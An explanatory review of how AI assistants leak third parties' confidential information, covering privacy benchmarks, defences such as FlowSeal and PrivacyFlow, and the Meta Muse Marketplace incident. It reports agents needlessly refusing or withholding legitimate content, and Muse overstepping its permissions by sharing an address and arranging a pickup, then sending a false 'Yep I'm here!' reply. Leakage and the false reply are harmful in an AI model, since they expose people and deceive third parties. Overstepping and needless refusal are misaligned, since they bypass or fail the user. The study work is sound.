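| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Changing only the framework shifted Opus 5's rate by 11 points, so a score applies to the whole product and can't be assumed to hold for the same model in another product.

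Opus 5 tended to leak on the same tasks in each of the five runs. It leaked at least once in 46.0% of tasks, compared with the roughly 86% expected if every run had an independent 32.5% chance of a leak. Calculating the risk over many similar errands as if they were independent can therefore overstate it. However, an errand that causes a leak once will probably cause one again.

These rates aren't forecasts either, because the researchers first ran every candidate task on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and kept only the tasks where it leaked. GPT-6 Astra leaked in fewer than half of them, but part of this apparent improvement is luck, since GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have avoided some of the same leaks on a second attempt.

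Agents protected some kinds of information much better than others. They leaked 17.1% of the protected credit-card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They also broke laws on medical information less often than the broad provisions of the GDPR. Ana's diagnosis would be among the better-protected kinds. But agents might treat a calendar entry showing that she and Ben will be at the hospital on Friday as ordinary scheduling, even though it would also reveal her condition. Agents leaked more from the calendar than from any other application.

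The rate for preferences should be read with some caution. A human annotator who checked 50 tasks agreed with 94.3% of the protected labels, but one of the disagreements was that hotel staff could reasonably hear a guest's preferences to provide better service. Some of the most frequent "leaks" may therefore be disclosures that the guest would welcome.

### Leaks that build up in memory

By the time of Ben's errand, his assistant may have stored Ana's news as one fact among hundreds. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation with synthetic users. According to Sharma and colleagues, there are ten users, and their assistants remember an average of 147 facts about each, on matters such as health, money, housing and relationships. Each user has 49 tasks, such as writing to a landlord or an employer. GPT-5, again in personas with different attitudes to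 privacy, decided which facts were appropriate for which task. The same medical history may be necessary in a letter to a psychiatrist but out of place in a loan application. The abstract reports that frontier models disclosed up to 69% of facts inappropriately.

*It Takes Two* (2026) uses the same benchmark to track leaks over time. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the share of facts leaked at least once rose with every batch of tasks, reaching about 26% after 48 tasks. If the leaks were independent, each fact would need only about a 0.6% chance of leaking per task to produce that total, and a single-task test would be unlikely to reveal so low a rate. Because the result comes from one small model, it is better evidence that leaks accumulate than of how fast they would accumulate in Ben's assistant.

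Training an assistant to be more helpful can make this worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that a model fine-tuned for helpfulness began disclosing facts from memory where they didn't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. CIMemories would treat the dispute as the user's own information, though it presumably involves relatives too, and the benchmark doesn't account for their interests.

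### Conversations between agents

An assistant that arranges something with another person's assistant has several chances to say too much. *Loose Lips* turns CIMemories into conversations between two agents. One represents the user and starts the conversation, and the other plays the recipient, such as a landlord or psychiatrist. The paper pairs each of the ten profiles with the other nine on 49 tasks, which gives 4,410 conversations.

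Sharma and colleagues compared one-turn and six-turn conversations. Without privacy instructions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking disclosed about 1.6% of the inappropriate facts in one turn and 4.9% in six. These figures look much smaller than AgentCIBench's because they measure the share of facts disclosed, while AgentCIBench's measure the share of tasks with a disclosure. If 100 of a user's facts are inappropriate for a task, a model that discloses 4.9% of them tells the landlord roughly five.

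Sharma and colleagues conclude that leakage compounds as conversations get longer, but the evidence is uneven. They compared two conversation lengths for three models, and the leakage rate tripled in one, rose by less than half in Llama 3.1 8B, and barely changed in Qwen3-8B-Thinking. In the six-turn conversations, most models leaked more in the first turn or two than later. The more robust result is that no model in the study combined thorough work with low leakage. However, all seven models that played the user's agent were open and fairly small, and Opus 4.7's result in AgentCIBench suggests that a stronger model can do both.

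Negotiation gives agents a reason to disclose private information. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) put three to seven agents into each of 200 negotiations, over matters such as funding or university admissions, and gave each agent private information that affects what its user can accept. Every negotiation has a solution if the agents reveal everything, so withholding information makes a solution harder to reach. *MAGPIE* is also one of the few tests with a stated rule, because in one condition the agents' instructions listed the private items and the penalties for revealing them. In the other condition, the agents had to work out for themselves what was sensitive.

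The explicit rule helped a little. GPT-5 revealed 35.1% of the private items without it and 25.0% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 56.0% to 50.7%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 35.7% to 31.6%. Most of these disclosures were hints. With the rule, GPT-5 fully revealed 5.0% of the items and gave partial clues to another 20.0%. An agent in Ben's position might follow "don't tell the others" literally and still write that Ana "has a lot to cope with at the moment".

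This doesn't show that stated rules are ineffective, because the rule competed with a task for which the information was useful. Ben's colleagues, by contrast, can plan their week without Ana's diagnosis. The rule also came from the agent's own side. Gupta and colleagues point out that MAGPIE attaches a penalty to each item instead of judging who may receive it. One private item is that a chairman supports funding a charity because he expects a personal donation from it. MAGPIE counts revealing this as a leak, though the other participants have a strong claim to know.

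### Group chats and inferences about other people

A message to a group has to be appropriate for every member. With K private facts and N recipients, an assistant has to judge K × N fact-recipient pairs, and one mistake is enough for a leak. MuPPET, Ruzzetti and colleagues' group-chat benchmark, tests this in 562 conversations among teams of 20. Each conversation ends with a colleague asking a legitimate question, such as one about scheduling, and a careless answer could reveal the user's health, family or immigration status.

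The researchers tested the same material in two versions to isolate the effect of the group. In one, only the colleague who had asked would see the answer, and in the other, everyone in the chat would. Both versions included a note about who should not learn the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14.2% of the private answers and 26.7% of the group answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9.9% and 23.5%. Llama 3.1 8B leaked it in about 60% of both.

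Without any such note, GPT-5.5 leaked in 49.0% of the group conversations and Gemini in 39.1%. That suggests the note helped, though the prompts also differed in other ways. The note is the closest match in these experiments to Ana's request, because it names the people who must not find out. But the user wrote it about their own secrets, and it was in the prompt when the model answered, whereas Ana's request came from someone other than the user and is in an old message.

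Chen and colleagues describe a related problem with shared voice assistants. If one user told the assistant something sensitive, it could reveal this to another user who asked about it later. They also summarise a 2026 study of "second-hand privacy harms" by Minje Kim and Keeheon Lee. Agents with access to someone's messages, e-mails, calendars and documents could combine scattered details to infer sensitive things about that person's relatives and friends.

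Such inferences are hard for the benchmarks to score. AgentCIBench checks an output against a list of items and counts a leak only if the text supports it. If the list contained only "cancer", a message saying that Ben was taking Ana to the hospital would pass. MuPPET's judge also counts a strong implication as a leak, which is closer to how colleagues read messages. But that judge works only from the agent's memory, so it can't account for what the team has already noticed, such as Ana wearing a headscarf.

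### Failures that the scores miss

None of these tests is built around an agreement between a third party and her confidant, the starting point of communication privacy management theory (CPM).

| Test | Whose information | Stated rule | Who decided what was appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCIBench | Mostly the user's, sometimes colleagues' or contacts' | No place for one in the scenario | A search procedure run by language models; the researchers checked a sample |
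| CI-Work | The company's and its staff's | No place for one in the task | A language model, with human checks |
| AgentCIScope | Often a third party's, such as a job applicant's | A contract that the agent never sees | A language model in three personas, plus privacy law |
| CIMemories and its dialogue version | The user's | Not in the profiles or tasks | GPT-5 in three personas |
| MAGPIE | The user's | In one condition, from the agent's own side | A language model, with human revision |
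| MuPPET | The user's | In one comparison, from the user | The researchers, who counted any disclosure of the sensitive facts |

AgentCIScope's contracts could express much of what CPM requires, since they record whom each item is about and who must not receive it. In the published case, the personas speak as the applicant and object that a status email "does not need my criminal-record disclosure", but a model generated that objection. Requiring all three personas to agree also removes the cases where people differ, such as whether Ana would accept "a medical appointment".

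Such labels don't capture a rule that is stricter than custom. Suppose Ana had also asked Ben not to let the team know that they would be away together, because people gossip. The message "Ana and I will both be away on Friday" would then break her rule, but it would probably get full marks on all the benchmarks, since it contains everything the team needs and nothing most people consider sensitive.

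The opposite mistake is needless withholding. Ana might tire of evasions and ask Ben to tell the team about the treatment before she comes back. An assistant that still wrote only that she was away would be withholding information she wanted shared. A test with labels fixed in advance would pass that message and count the one she asked for as a leak. Under CPM, ignoring her permission would be a failure too.

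The utility scores detect some withholding, and Chen and colleagues note that CI evaluations have found agents holding back information they could legitimately share. Examples include GPT-5.4's many refusals in AgentCIBench and DeepSeek-R1's missing entries in CI-Work. But utility scores measure whether the agent provided what the user's task needed. A message can satisfy Ben and the team and still leave out something Ana wanted them to know.

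Permission also changes over time, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their yes-or-no labels leave this out. To test this, a benchmark would have to include the messages in which Ana changes her rule and check whether the agent followed her latest rule.

A good confidant asks when the rule doesn't cover a case. AgentCIBench counts an empty or deflecting output as a refusal, and AgentCIScope scores an agent on how fully it completes the request. An assistant that stopped to ask Ben whether Ana would mind the word "hospital" would probably lose marks in both, although asking may be the best thing it could do. Developers who train agents to score well on such tests could unintentionally discourage them from asking.

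A permitted disclosure can also go wrong. If Ben is allowed to tell the manager why Ana needs Friday off, the manager becomes another co-owner of the news and needs to know that the rest of the team hasn't heard it. A message that gave the manager the right facts but left out "please keep this to yourself" would pass every test described here. The manager could then wish Ana well in front of everyone on Monday without realising that she had asked for the news to be kept private.

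## How an assistant can be built to follow co-owners' rules

Ana's request could limit what Ben's assistant does at five points: when it receives her message, stores the contents, retrieves them for a task, drafts a message, or sends one. Researchers have built controls for all five. An early control is applied before Ben's later requests are known, while a late one may have access only to the finished text and not to the promise that applies to it.

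### Entry and storage

The simplest protection is to keep information from the assistant. The entry controls that Chen and colleagues found mostly filter sounds and images, but Ben could do something similar for text by excluding his conversation with Ana. That would also exclude her request for silence, which is in the same conversation as her diagnosis. If his calendar also contained her name and the word "oncology", the assistant would still have her secret but wouldn't know she had asked Ben to keep it.

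A better approach is to attach the rule to the information. Information-flow control does this by labelling data and restricting where labelled data may go. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) built FlowSeal, a system in which each protected record carries its owner, its category and a list of people who may receive it. The labels come from facts such as an e-mail's sender field, so they don't depend on a model's guess about what is sensitive. In one scenario, which is very close to Ana's, an agent working for Jane holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, and Mark, not Jane, has to consent before anyone else receives it.

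Labels also have to survive rewriting, because an assistant usually summarises what it has read. FlowSeal gives a summary the restrictions of all its sources. If R(x) is the set of people who may receive x, the rule amounts to:

R(summary) = R(source 1) ∩ R(source 2) ∩ … ∩ R(source k)

Everyone may see the team's calendar, but only Ben may see Ana's message, so a summary of both could go only to Ben. The drawback is that restrictions accumulate. Ben might be the only person allowed to read a weekly digest based on 30 private messages, even if nothing in it was sensitive. Shim and colleagues cite work on this problem, known as label creep.

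*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, describes leaks from combining data and leaks from inferences across sessions as the two least-protected risks. It found that only information-flow control covers both. These risks matter for Ana because her colleagues could work out her illness from several harmless-looking details.

### Retrieval

Assistants commonly search the user's files for material related to a request and add what they find to the model's input. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose adding an item only if everyone involved in the exchange is allowed to see it. If Alice asks for a reply to Bob with Charlie copied in, the software checks the permissions of all three. If any of them lacks access to an item, the assistant must get Alice's consent or, if it is working unsupervised,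 leave the item out.

This check doesn't depend on a model noticing that something is private, and it would work well for Ben's errand. The team can't open his messages or his private calendar, so the model would have only his request, in which he mentions that he and Ana will miss Friday. It could pass that on but not the reason, because it wouldn't have read it.

Bhatt and colleagues argue for the principle without measuring how many leaks it prevents or how many tasks it spoils. Microsoft offers customers Bhatt and colleagues' related method for choosing training documents, but that isn't evidence about e-mail. Access lists can be too strict, because they don't record what people have agreed to. If Ana had let Ben give the manager her treatment dates, the dates would still be in a message the manager can't open. Access lists can also be too loose. If Ana had written to Ben and the manager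 together, both could open the message, but she might not want Ben's assistant to mention it in an e-mail about the budget. Consent also comes from the owner of the mailbox, in this case Ben.

### Drafting

The easiest measures to add are instructions to the model. Goel and Gurevych tested three on AgentCIBench. The first is to read only the fields the task requires and omit neighbouring content. The second is to follow four criteria: necessity, appropriateness for the recipient, isolation of sources and a neutral voice. The third is to name the recipient, and the norms that apply to that recipient, before writing anything.

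Without these instructions, three models leaked in an average of 51.7% of the tasks they attempted. With them, the average fell to 19.0%, 15.8% and 16.2% respectively. Utility rose by 16 to 23 points, so the agents weren't simply writing less. More than half of the improvement from naming the recipient came from DeepSeek v4 Pro, whose leak rate fell from 92.4% to 29.1% of attempted tasks.

Instructions worked less well in other tests. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested a general instruction to preserve the user's privacy. The instruction changed the share of steps without a violation by at most 3.2 points, and lowered that share for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In *PrivacyAlign*, a privacy prompt reduced leaks for all six proprietary models, but Claude Opus 4.7 then left out necessary information in 16.5% of its responses, up from 10.8%. Goel and Gurevych's instructions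 may have worked better because they were more specific. Their tasks were also shorter than those in *PrivacyFlow*, where agents worked through a series of errands in a changing mailbox.

Naming the recipient would help Ana because her rule is about recipients. But it wouldn't make the assistant look for her rule.

#### Checking the consequences first

PrivacyFlow, the system that Staab and colleagues built, makes the agent plan each disclosure before acting. The agent notes who each piece of information is about, who created it, and for what purpose. It estimates what each recipient already knows, then works out what they could infer from the new message. In a pilot study, an agenda never mentioned a confidential audit, but its reference to "remediation actions" revealed the audit to the manager under review.

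If a plan reveals too much, PrivacyFlow first tries to omit the detail, then to make it less precise, then to mask it, and asks the user only as a last resort. Omission takes priority when even a vaguer phrase would reveal the secret. PrivacyFlow puts sensitive information about third parties in its highest risk tier and blocks high-risk disclosures of that information, however useful they would be.

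Staab and colleagues tested six models on 986 sequences of four to eight errands. PrivacyFlow cut the number of steps with a privacy violation by 53–80%, but its cost varied a lot between models:

| Model | Sequences without a violation | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% → 75.1% | 97.0% → 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% → 81.7% | 84.6% → 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% → 75.3% | 92.2% → 76.6% |
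| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% → 69.8% | 90.2% → 71.6% |

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the extra planning also took 3.9 times as long and used 2.9 times as much text. PrivacyFlow caused 240 new task failures for that model, but 201 of them brought no privacy benefit because they occurred on steps where neither version leaked anything. Most of these failures were incomplete actions, such as a message without an essential detail.

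The agent can also misjudge who has given permission. In one case, it treated a customs broker's broad request for technical specifications as authorisation to send a secret formula. Staab and colleagues kept labels such as "confidential" out of the test material, so the results measure how well PrivacyFlow infers expectations, not how well it would obey a request like Ana's.

#### Training on people's judgments

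Training can make a model more discreet without a detailed plan for every message. *PrivacyAlign* collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people, who compared pairs of agent responses, marked leaks and omissions, and explained their choices. During training, the model writes four responses to the same task. A judge model, given the annotators' comments on that task, compares each pair on a scale from −2 to +2, and a response's reward is its average margin over the other three. Very short responses lose points, so the model can't earn a high reward by writing almost nothing.

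This training reduced the leak rate of Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, a small open model, from 56.1% to 28.6%, and omissions fell slightly, from 53.4% to 51.2%. Training with a reward model that learned from the annotators' labels but not their explanations reduced leaks about as much but raised omissions to 62.4%. The explanations may therefore have helped the model learn what to keep as well as what to leave out. Only 32.6% of responses from the model trained using explanations avoided both leaks and omissions, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.5 without this training.

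Pairs of *PrivacyAlign*'s annotators agreed 78.4% of the time on whether a response leaked information, and Ana could easily side with the minority. Training of this kind teaches a model what people usually expect. It could also teach a model to search for the owner's request, and to ask when it finds none, if the training examples rewarded doing so, but *PrivacyAlign*'s annotators compared only finished responses.

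### Sending

The last chance to apply Ana's rule comes just before the message leaves. FlowSeal intercepts every outgoing message with code that the agent can't bypass. If the recipient isn't already authorised, a separate model receives the protected records and the proposed text, and returns either "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". The agent can then request permission, but only the record's owner can give it, so Ben's assistant would have to ask Ana.

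Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal mainly against people deliberately trying to obtain protected information. With FlowSeal, agents leaked at most 3.3% of protected items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative. But the harmless tasks didn't call for any protected information, so they don't show how FlowSeal would handle a message that needs to include a small part of a secret.

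Ben's errand is that kind of task. The checking model has to block anything that someone could derive from a protected record. If Ana wrote that her treatment was on Friday, then "Ana and I will both be away on Friday" follows from her message, and a checker that applied the rule literally would block it. Storing her absence separately from the reason for it would make this mistake less likely.

Goel and Gurevych found a similar problem with a simpler filter, a separate model that removed private details from finished drafts without information about the task. The filter cut leakage from 37.7% to 10.2%, but it also removed details the recipient needed, so utility fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

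Commercial agents often ask the user to approve an action instead. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five of them and found that they tended to offer only one alternative to constant requests, an AI-based safeguard that users couldn't always control. Few of the research systems it reviewed let users edit or withdraw a permission they had already given. Approval prompts would do little for Ana anyway, because they go to Ben.

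### Software that negotiated between co-owners

Ana and Ben can't bargain over the message in any of these systems. Earlier software for social networks did allow for bargaining. Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, designed a mediator for items that affect several people, such as group photos. Each person states which contacts may see the item. If they disagree about a contact, the mediator estimates how willing each of them would be to give way:

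willingness = ½ × [(5 − I) ÷ (5 + I) + (5 − S) ÷ (5 + S)]

The mediator estimates the item's sensitivity, S, from how close a contact must be (on a scale from 0 to 5) before the person would share the item with them. The importance of the decision about this contact, I, is the gap between that threshold and the contact's actual closeness. A willingness above 0.5 counts as high.

Suppose Ben wants to post a photo of Ana in a headscarf, and their colleague Carl would be able to see it. Ana would share it only with close friends (S = 4), and Carl is an acquaintance (closeness 1), so I = 3 and her willingness to give way is about 0.18. Ben would share it even with acquaintances (S = 1), and his closeness to Carl is 2, so I = 1 and his willingness is about 0.67. The mediator therefore proposes that Ben give way and withhold the photo from Carl. It would also propose withholding the photo if both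 were unwilling to give way. If neither minded much, it would follow the majority, with an extra vote for the uploader in a tie.

Such and Criado asked 50 people to imagine themselves in ten photos each and to decide whether they would concede. The mediator matched their decisions more often than three simpler rules, which ranked in this order: giving everyone a veto, majority voting, and letting the uploader decide. Most social networks let the uploader decide, and an assistant that follows only Ben's wishes does the same. However, the participants had nothing at stake and may have been more accommodating than they would be with their own photos.

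Research on language models has taken up the problem of conflicts between co-owners but has adopted few of the earlier methods for resolving them. Hussain and colleagues connect IDP-Bench to the earlier work on these conflicts. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests agents that receive conflicting instructions, but only from people who all use the agent. Chen and colleagues found proposals to draw on social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences, but no demonstrated mechanism that reliably turns several people's preferences into a plan that is both workable and fair.

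One reason is that the mediator needs a list of the co-owners and their preferences. Such and Criado left detecting co-owners to other software, and Ana has never entered her preferences anywhere. The mediator also makes a yes-or-no decision about each contact, while an assistant chooses among many possible wordings. Computing time was another obstacle for some of this software. Such and Rovatsos (2014), in *Privacy Policy Negotiation in Social Media*, had to add shortcuts because the complexity of their negotiation method grew exponentially.

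The mediator treats everyone in a photo as an equal party. But under communication privacy management theory (CPM), Ana is the original owner of her news, so a compromise halfway between her preferences and someone else's would not obviously be fair to her.

Negotiation would be more practical if Ana had an assistant too. *PACCART* (2023) describes privacy agents that settle such conflicts while revealing as little as possible about their users' constraints. Later systems should keep that feature, because telling someone that Ana objects to the word "hospital" would reveal nearly as much as using the word.

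### A design for Ben's errand

The following design is an untested illustration that combines parts of these systems. When Ana's message arrives, the assistant stores a short record with it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Information | Ana is having cancer treatment and needs a lift on Friday |
| Source | Ana's message to Ben, with its date |
| People concerned | Ana, the original owner, and Ben, a co-owner |
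| Stated rule | "Don't tell the others at work" |
| Who can change the rule | Ana |
| Linked items | The hospital entry in Ben's calendar |

The link is important because the calendar entry could reveal the same secret, even though Ben wrote it himself.

When Ben asks the assistant to tell the team why he and Ana will miss Friday, it first works out what the team needs to know, which is who will be away. It then looks for the least detailed and least identifying message that tells them this. If Ana's leave is already in the team calendar, "I'll be away on Friday" is enough, and it doesn't connect Ben's absence with hers. Otherwise, the assistant drafts "Ana and I will both be away on Friday". It checks the draft against Ana's rule and considers what colleagues could infer from it.

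Because the draft leaves out the reason Ben wanted included, the assistant should show it to him before sending it and point out Ana's request, so that he can check with her. Ben should normally ask her himself, because a question from his software might arrive in her work account, where someone else could read it.

If Ana agrees to the wording "a medical appointment", the assistant stores her reply as a new rule for that audience and keeps the old rule about the diagnosis. If she lets Ben tell the manager everything, the message to the manager should include her condition that the manager not share it with anyone else.

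#### Where the design would fail

Ana may have made her request in the car, where the assistant couldn't record it, and many people never state a rule. The assistant would then have to rely on what people generally expect about health news. It should mark any rule it infers this way as a guess, so that Ben can correct it and nobody later mistakes it for Ana's own words.

An assistant could also attribute information to the wrong person. Suppose Ana's sister writes to Ben about Ana's cancer treatment. An assistant that relied on the sender field would treat the sister as the owner of that information and accept her permission to tell the team. If the assistant confused two people called Ana, it might ask the wrong one for permission to mention her cancer treatment, and the question itself would leak the information.

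Too many questions would make the assistant tiresome. In Staab and colleagues' tests, PrivacyFlow consulted the user in 3.1% of steps with Gemini 3.8 Flash, 25.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 89.4% with GPT-5.4. Someone who gives an assistant 20 one-step errands a day would therefore get about four questions a week with Flash, five a day with Pro and 18 a day with GPT-5.4. At 18 a day, Ben would probably start approving everything without reading it.

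In those tests, a language model played the users and accepted most proposals. Staab and colleagues also calculated an adjusted score that counts an approved disclosure as respecting privacy. With this adjustment, GPT-5.4 leaked nothing and achieved at least half the possible utility in 98.2% of sequences, up from 69.9%. The adjustment is reasonable when the information belongs to the user, but if it belongs to Ana, Ben's approval doesn't show that her privacy was respected.

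The hardest problem to avoid is that, over the years, Ben's assistant would build up an index of who is ill, in debt or looking for another job, without those people's agreement. The index would be easier to search than the old messages, and therefore more damaging if it leaked. The assistant could store a pointer to Ana's message instead of copying the diagnosis, and keep the index on Ben's own device. If it deleted her rule after a few months, the message would remain without protection, so the rule and the information should be deleted together. Even that may not work as intended, since Chen and colleagues report that deletion and redaction in shared memory systems did not always restrict information consistently.

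### Whether the user may overrule a co-owner

Suppose Ben reads the draft and Ana's request, and tells the assistant to mention the cancer anyway.

The first reason to obey Ben is that the assistant works for him. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that an agent dealing with other people must stay loyal to the person it represents. If any message in Ben's inbox could bind his assistant, a harasser could write "keep this between us" and stop it from helping him report the harassment. A manager could do the same to hide a safety violation. CPM doesn't guard against this, because it describes an imposed silence in the same terms as any other privacy rule. Ben may also know something that isn't in his messages, such as that Ana changed her mind over lunch. And he can always type the sentence himself, so a refusal wouldn't protect Ana if he were determined to tell.

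However, Ana would bear most of the harm, and nobody can undo it. Ben accepted her news on a condition, and hiring help doesn't release him from it. A human secretary who knew about the promise could decently decline to write the message without claiming any authority over Ben. He would also have less reason to complain about a refusal because he could type the message himself in less than a minute. Refusing would at least make him break the promise himself, which might give him time to reconsider.

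The defences described above differ on whether the user can approve a disclosure. FlowSeal requires the owner's consent and has no exception for the user's wishes. PrivacyFlow lets the user approve uncertain disclosures but blocks high-risk ones about third parties. A strict block is easier to justify when it stops outsiders from getting Ana's information than when it stops Ben, who already has it and may have a good reason to share it.

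What the assistant should do depends largely on whether Ben is really overruling Ana. His original request doesn't show that he is, because he may have forgotten his promise or expected something vague. The assistant should never infer from a general instruction, or from his relaxed attitude to his own privacy, that he wants to break someone's confidence. If he isn't available to confirm, it should keep to Ana's rule.

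Once Ben has seen Ana's request and repeated his instruction, the assistant should probably let him decide in most cases. It can't reliably tell a cruel disclosure from a justified one, and some of its mistakes would silence people who need help. It could still reasonably decline when the disclosure would do serious harm and serves no purpose that a less revealing message wouldn't. Ben's errand meets both conditions. But if Ana collapsed at work and he wanted to tell the first-aider about her treatment, the assistant should help him at once.

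Any override should cover only the message in question. The assistant shouldn't record it as Ana's consent, and it should start from her rule again the next time Ben asks it to write to the team.

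## Notice, consent and repair for people who do not use the assistant

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new AI agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed on a price with a buyer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup, all without his knowledge, as Sataua recounts in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026).

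The information was Robb's own. He had entered the address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies, according to Arntz (2026), in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*. When the story broke, it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions, and Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, left the question open. But Robb published screenshots that show how he found out and how he repaired the damage.

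Late that night, Muse sent Robb a message explaining what had happened. *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times from that message. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15pm and wrote several times. At 9:27 an automatic reply told him "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't there. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized to the buyer from Robb's account and offered another day. Robb told Muse never to agree to a pickup without checking with him first. He and the buyer eventually made amends, and Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong.

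This is close to what CPM predicts after turbulence, which is an explanation followed by a new rule. Suppose instead that Ben's assistant has told the team about Ana's cancer. It might report this to Ben, but would have little reason to, since it did what he asked. Ana would have no message with times in it. If a colleague offered her sympathy, she couldn't tell whether Ben had talked, his assistant had written something, or somebody had guessed from the calendar. She also couldn't give the assistant a new rule herself, only ask Ben to do it.

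Ana would also find it harder to complain to the company. David Singleton of Meta's Muse team wrote that in similar earlier cases Muse had followed direct instructions and correctly asked for permission. Robb disputed this in his own case, because Muse had asked him about the sale only after the buyer arrived. Investigating permission makes sense when a user complains, but not when Ana does, because Ben could have approved every word and she would still have been wronged. The company might also be unable to show her what happened without revealing Ben's messages.

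One person in the Muse case, the buyer, was not a user. He may not have known that software was answering him, and its false message kept him waiting in the evening. He found out the message was false because he was standing outside the building. He could also respond by leaving a rating, though it counted against Robb and not Meta. Ana, by contrast, is harmed in a conversation that she isn't part of and won't be asked to rate.

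Chen and colleagues describe tested safeguards that record where an agent's instructions came from and which actions followed. Such records would help, but a record in Ben's account helps Ana only if Ben looks at it and tells her.

### Bargaining without the power to refuse

Some people know that a device is collecting information about them but can't negotiate over it. He, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, interviewed 18 domestic workers in the UK, such as nannies, carers and cleaners, and analysed the interviews with CPM. All the workers regularly dealt with AI devices both in an employer's home and in their own. The devices were cameras that can detect movement or a crying baby, and smart speakers that keep a history of what people have said. The workers' position is similar to a third party's, because someone else owns the device and chooses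 its settings, although these devices differ from an assistant that writes to colleagues.

One live-in nanny described a job with cameras in her bedroom, although her contract had not mentioned any cameras in the house. Others said contracts used vague terms such as "CCTV", which could cover a camera that interprets sounds without mentioning that feature or how long the employer would keep the footage. Migrant workers in particular feared losing a job, a visa or future placements if they objected. He et al. conclude that consent under these conditions was largely nominal.

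The agencies that place workers made this worse. Participants said the agencies listened to employers' complaints and offered no privacy training. He et al. call the agencies "institutional co-owners of privacy rules". The phrase reflects the agencies' influence, but it stretches CPM's concept of co-ownership, because the agencies helped set the terms of surveillance and, by the workers' account, took hardly any responsibility for the results. It would be clearer to say that other people wrote the rules for information the workers owned.

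One employer moved a camera from the bedroom to the living room when a worker asked, but other employers refused such requests for security reasons. Some participants saw advantages in cameras, such as having evidence in a dispute about what had happened with a child.

The person closest to Ana's position may be a worker the researchers never met. A nanny found that her employer's speaker still had data from this previous worker, including her name. "If her name is still stored, what about mine?" the nanny said. The previous worker had left the house, so even an employer willing to negotiate would have had nobody to negotiate with. She presumably didn't know that her data was still there or that her successor had found it.

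Several participants were more considerate of other people in their own homes, where they controlled the devices. One limited facial recognition and put stickers on the front door to warn passers-by. Another, who had disliked how employers watched her, said, "I won't do the same to people in my house." These accounts are encouraging, but people tend to describe themselves as considerate, and He and colleagues did not inspect the devices or interview employers or agencies. With 18 interviews, the study can show how unequal power undermines negotiation, but not how often this happens.

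### Passing the duty to the device's owner

Manufacturers might be expected to offer some protection to people who can't negotiate with a device's owner. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) looked for such protection for visitors, neighbours and passers-by in the privacy policies of 20 video doorbell and camera brands. It gave every brand full marks for explaining what it collects, what control the owner has, how it stores data and which laws it follows.

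| Question about bystanders | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the policy acknowledge that the device may record them? | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| Does it offer a practical way to inform them, or let them object? | 0 | 8 | 12 |

The paper's text describes the brands that mention bystanders as a minority, but its table lists 11 of 20 as clearly doing so. The second row is more important because it shows that most companies that mention bystanders do so to shift responsibility to the customer. Google Nest's policy begins one such passage with "You (not Nest) are responsible". EZVIZ requires customers to warrant that they have approval from anyone whose information they submit, and ADT requires them to declare that they have the authority to provide other people's information.

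Liu and colleagues read policies, which show what companies promise but not how their products behave. If an assistant provider used ADT's clause, Ben would be declaring that everyone who had ever written to him had authorised him to submit their messages. This would protect the company but give Ana nothing. Ben couldn't honestly say that Ana had authorised him, and he probably wouldn't read the clause.

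The researchers recommend plain explanations of what owners have to do, stickers and visible recording lights, ready-made consent forms, and areas that the camera doesn't record. These measures suit a front door, which people approach in person. For an inbox, the only equivalent of a sticker may be a notice in Ben's e-mail signature.

### The household exemption

European law gives people rights over data that others hold about them, but it leaves private life largely alone. The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Without that exemption, anyone with an address book would have a data controller's duties. (A controller decides why and how to process personal data, while a processor does so on a controller's behalf.)

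Two judgments of the EU's highest court limit the exemption. Both interpreted the directive that preceded the GDPR, whose exemption had almost the same wording. The first, from 2003, concerned Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish who had published web pages about her fellow volunteers. She mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The court treated this as health data and held that the exemption did not cover the pages, because an indefinite number of people could read them.

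In the second case, from 2014, František Ryneš put a camera on his family's house in the Czech Republic after repeated attacks on it. The camera also covered the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. The court held that recording even part of a public space is not purely a household activity. Without the household exemption, Ryneš had to justify the camera, but the court added that the law could still permit the recording if he had a legitimate interest in protecting his home and family.

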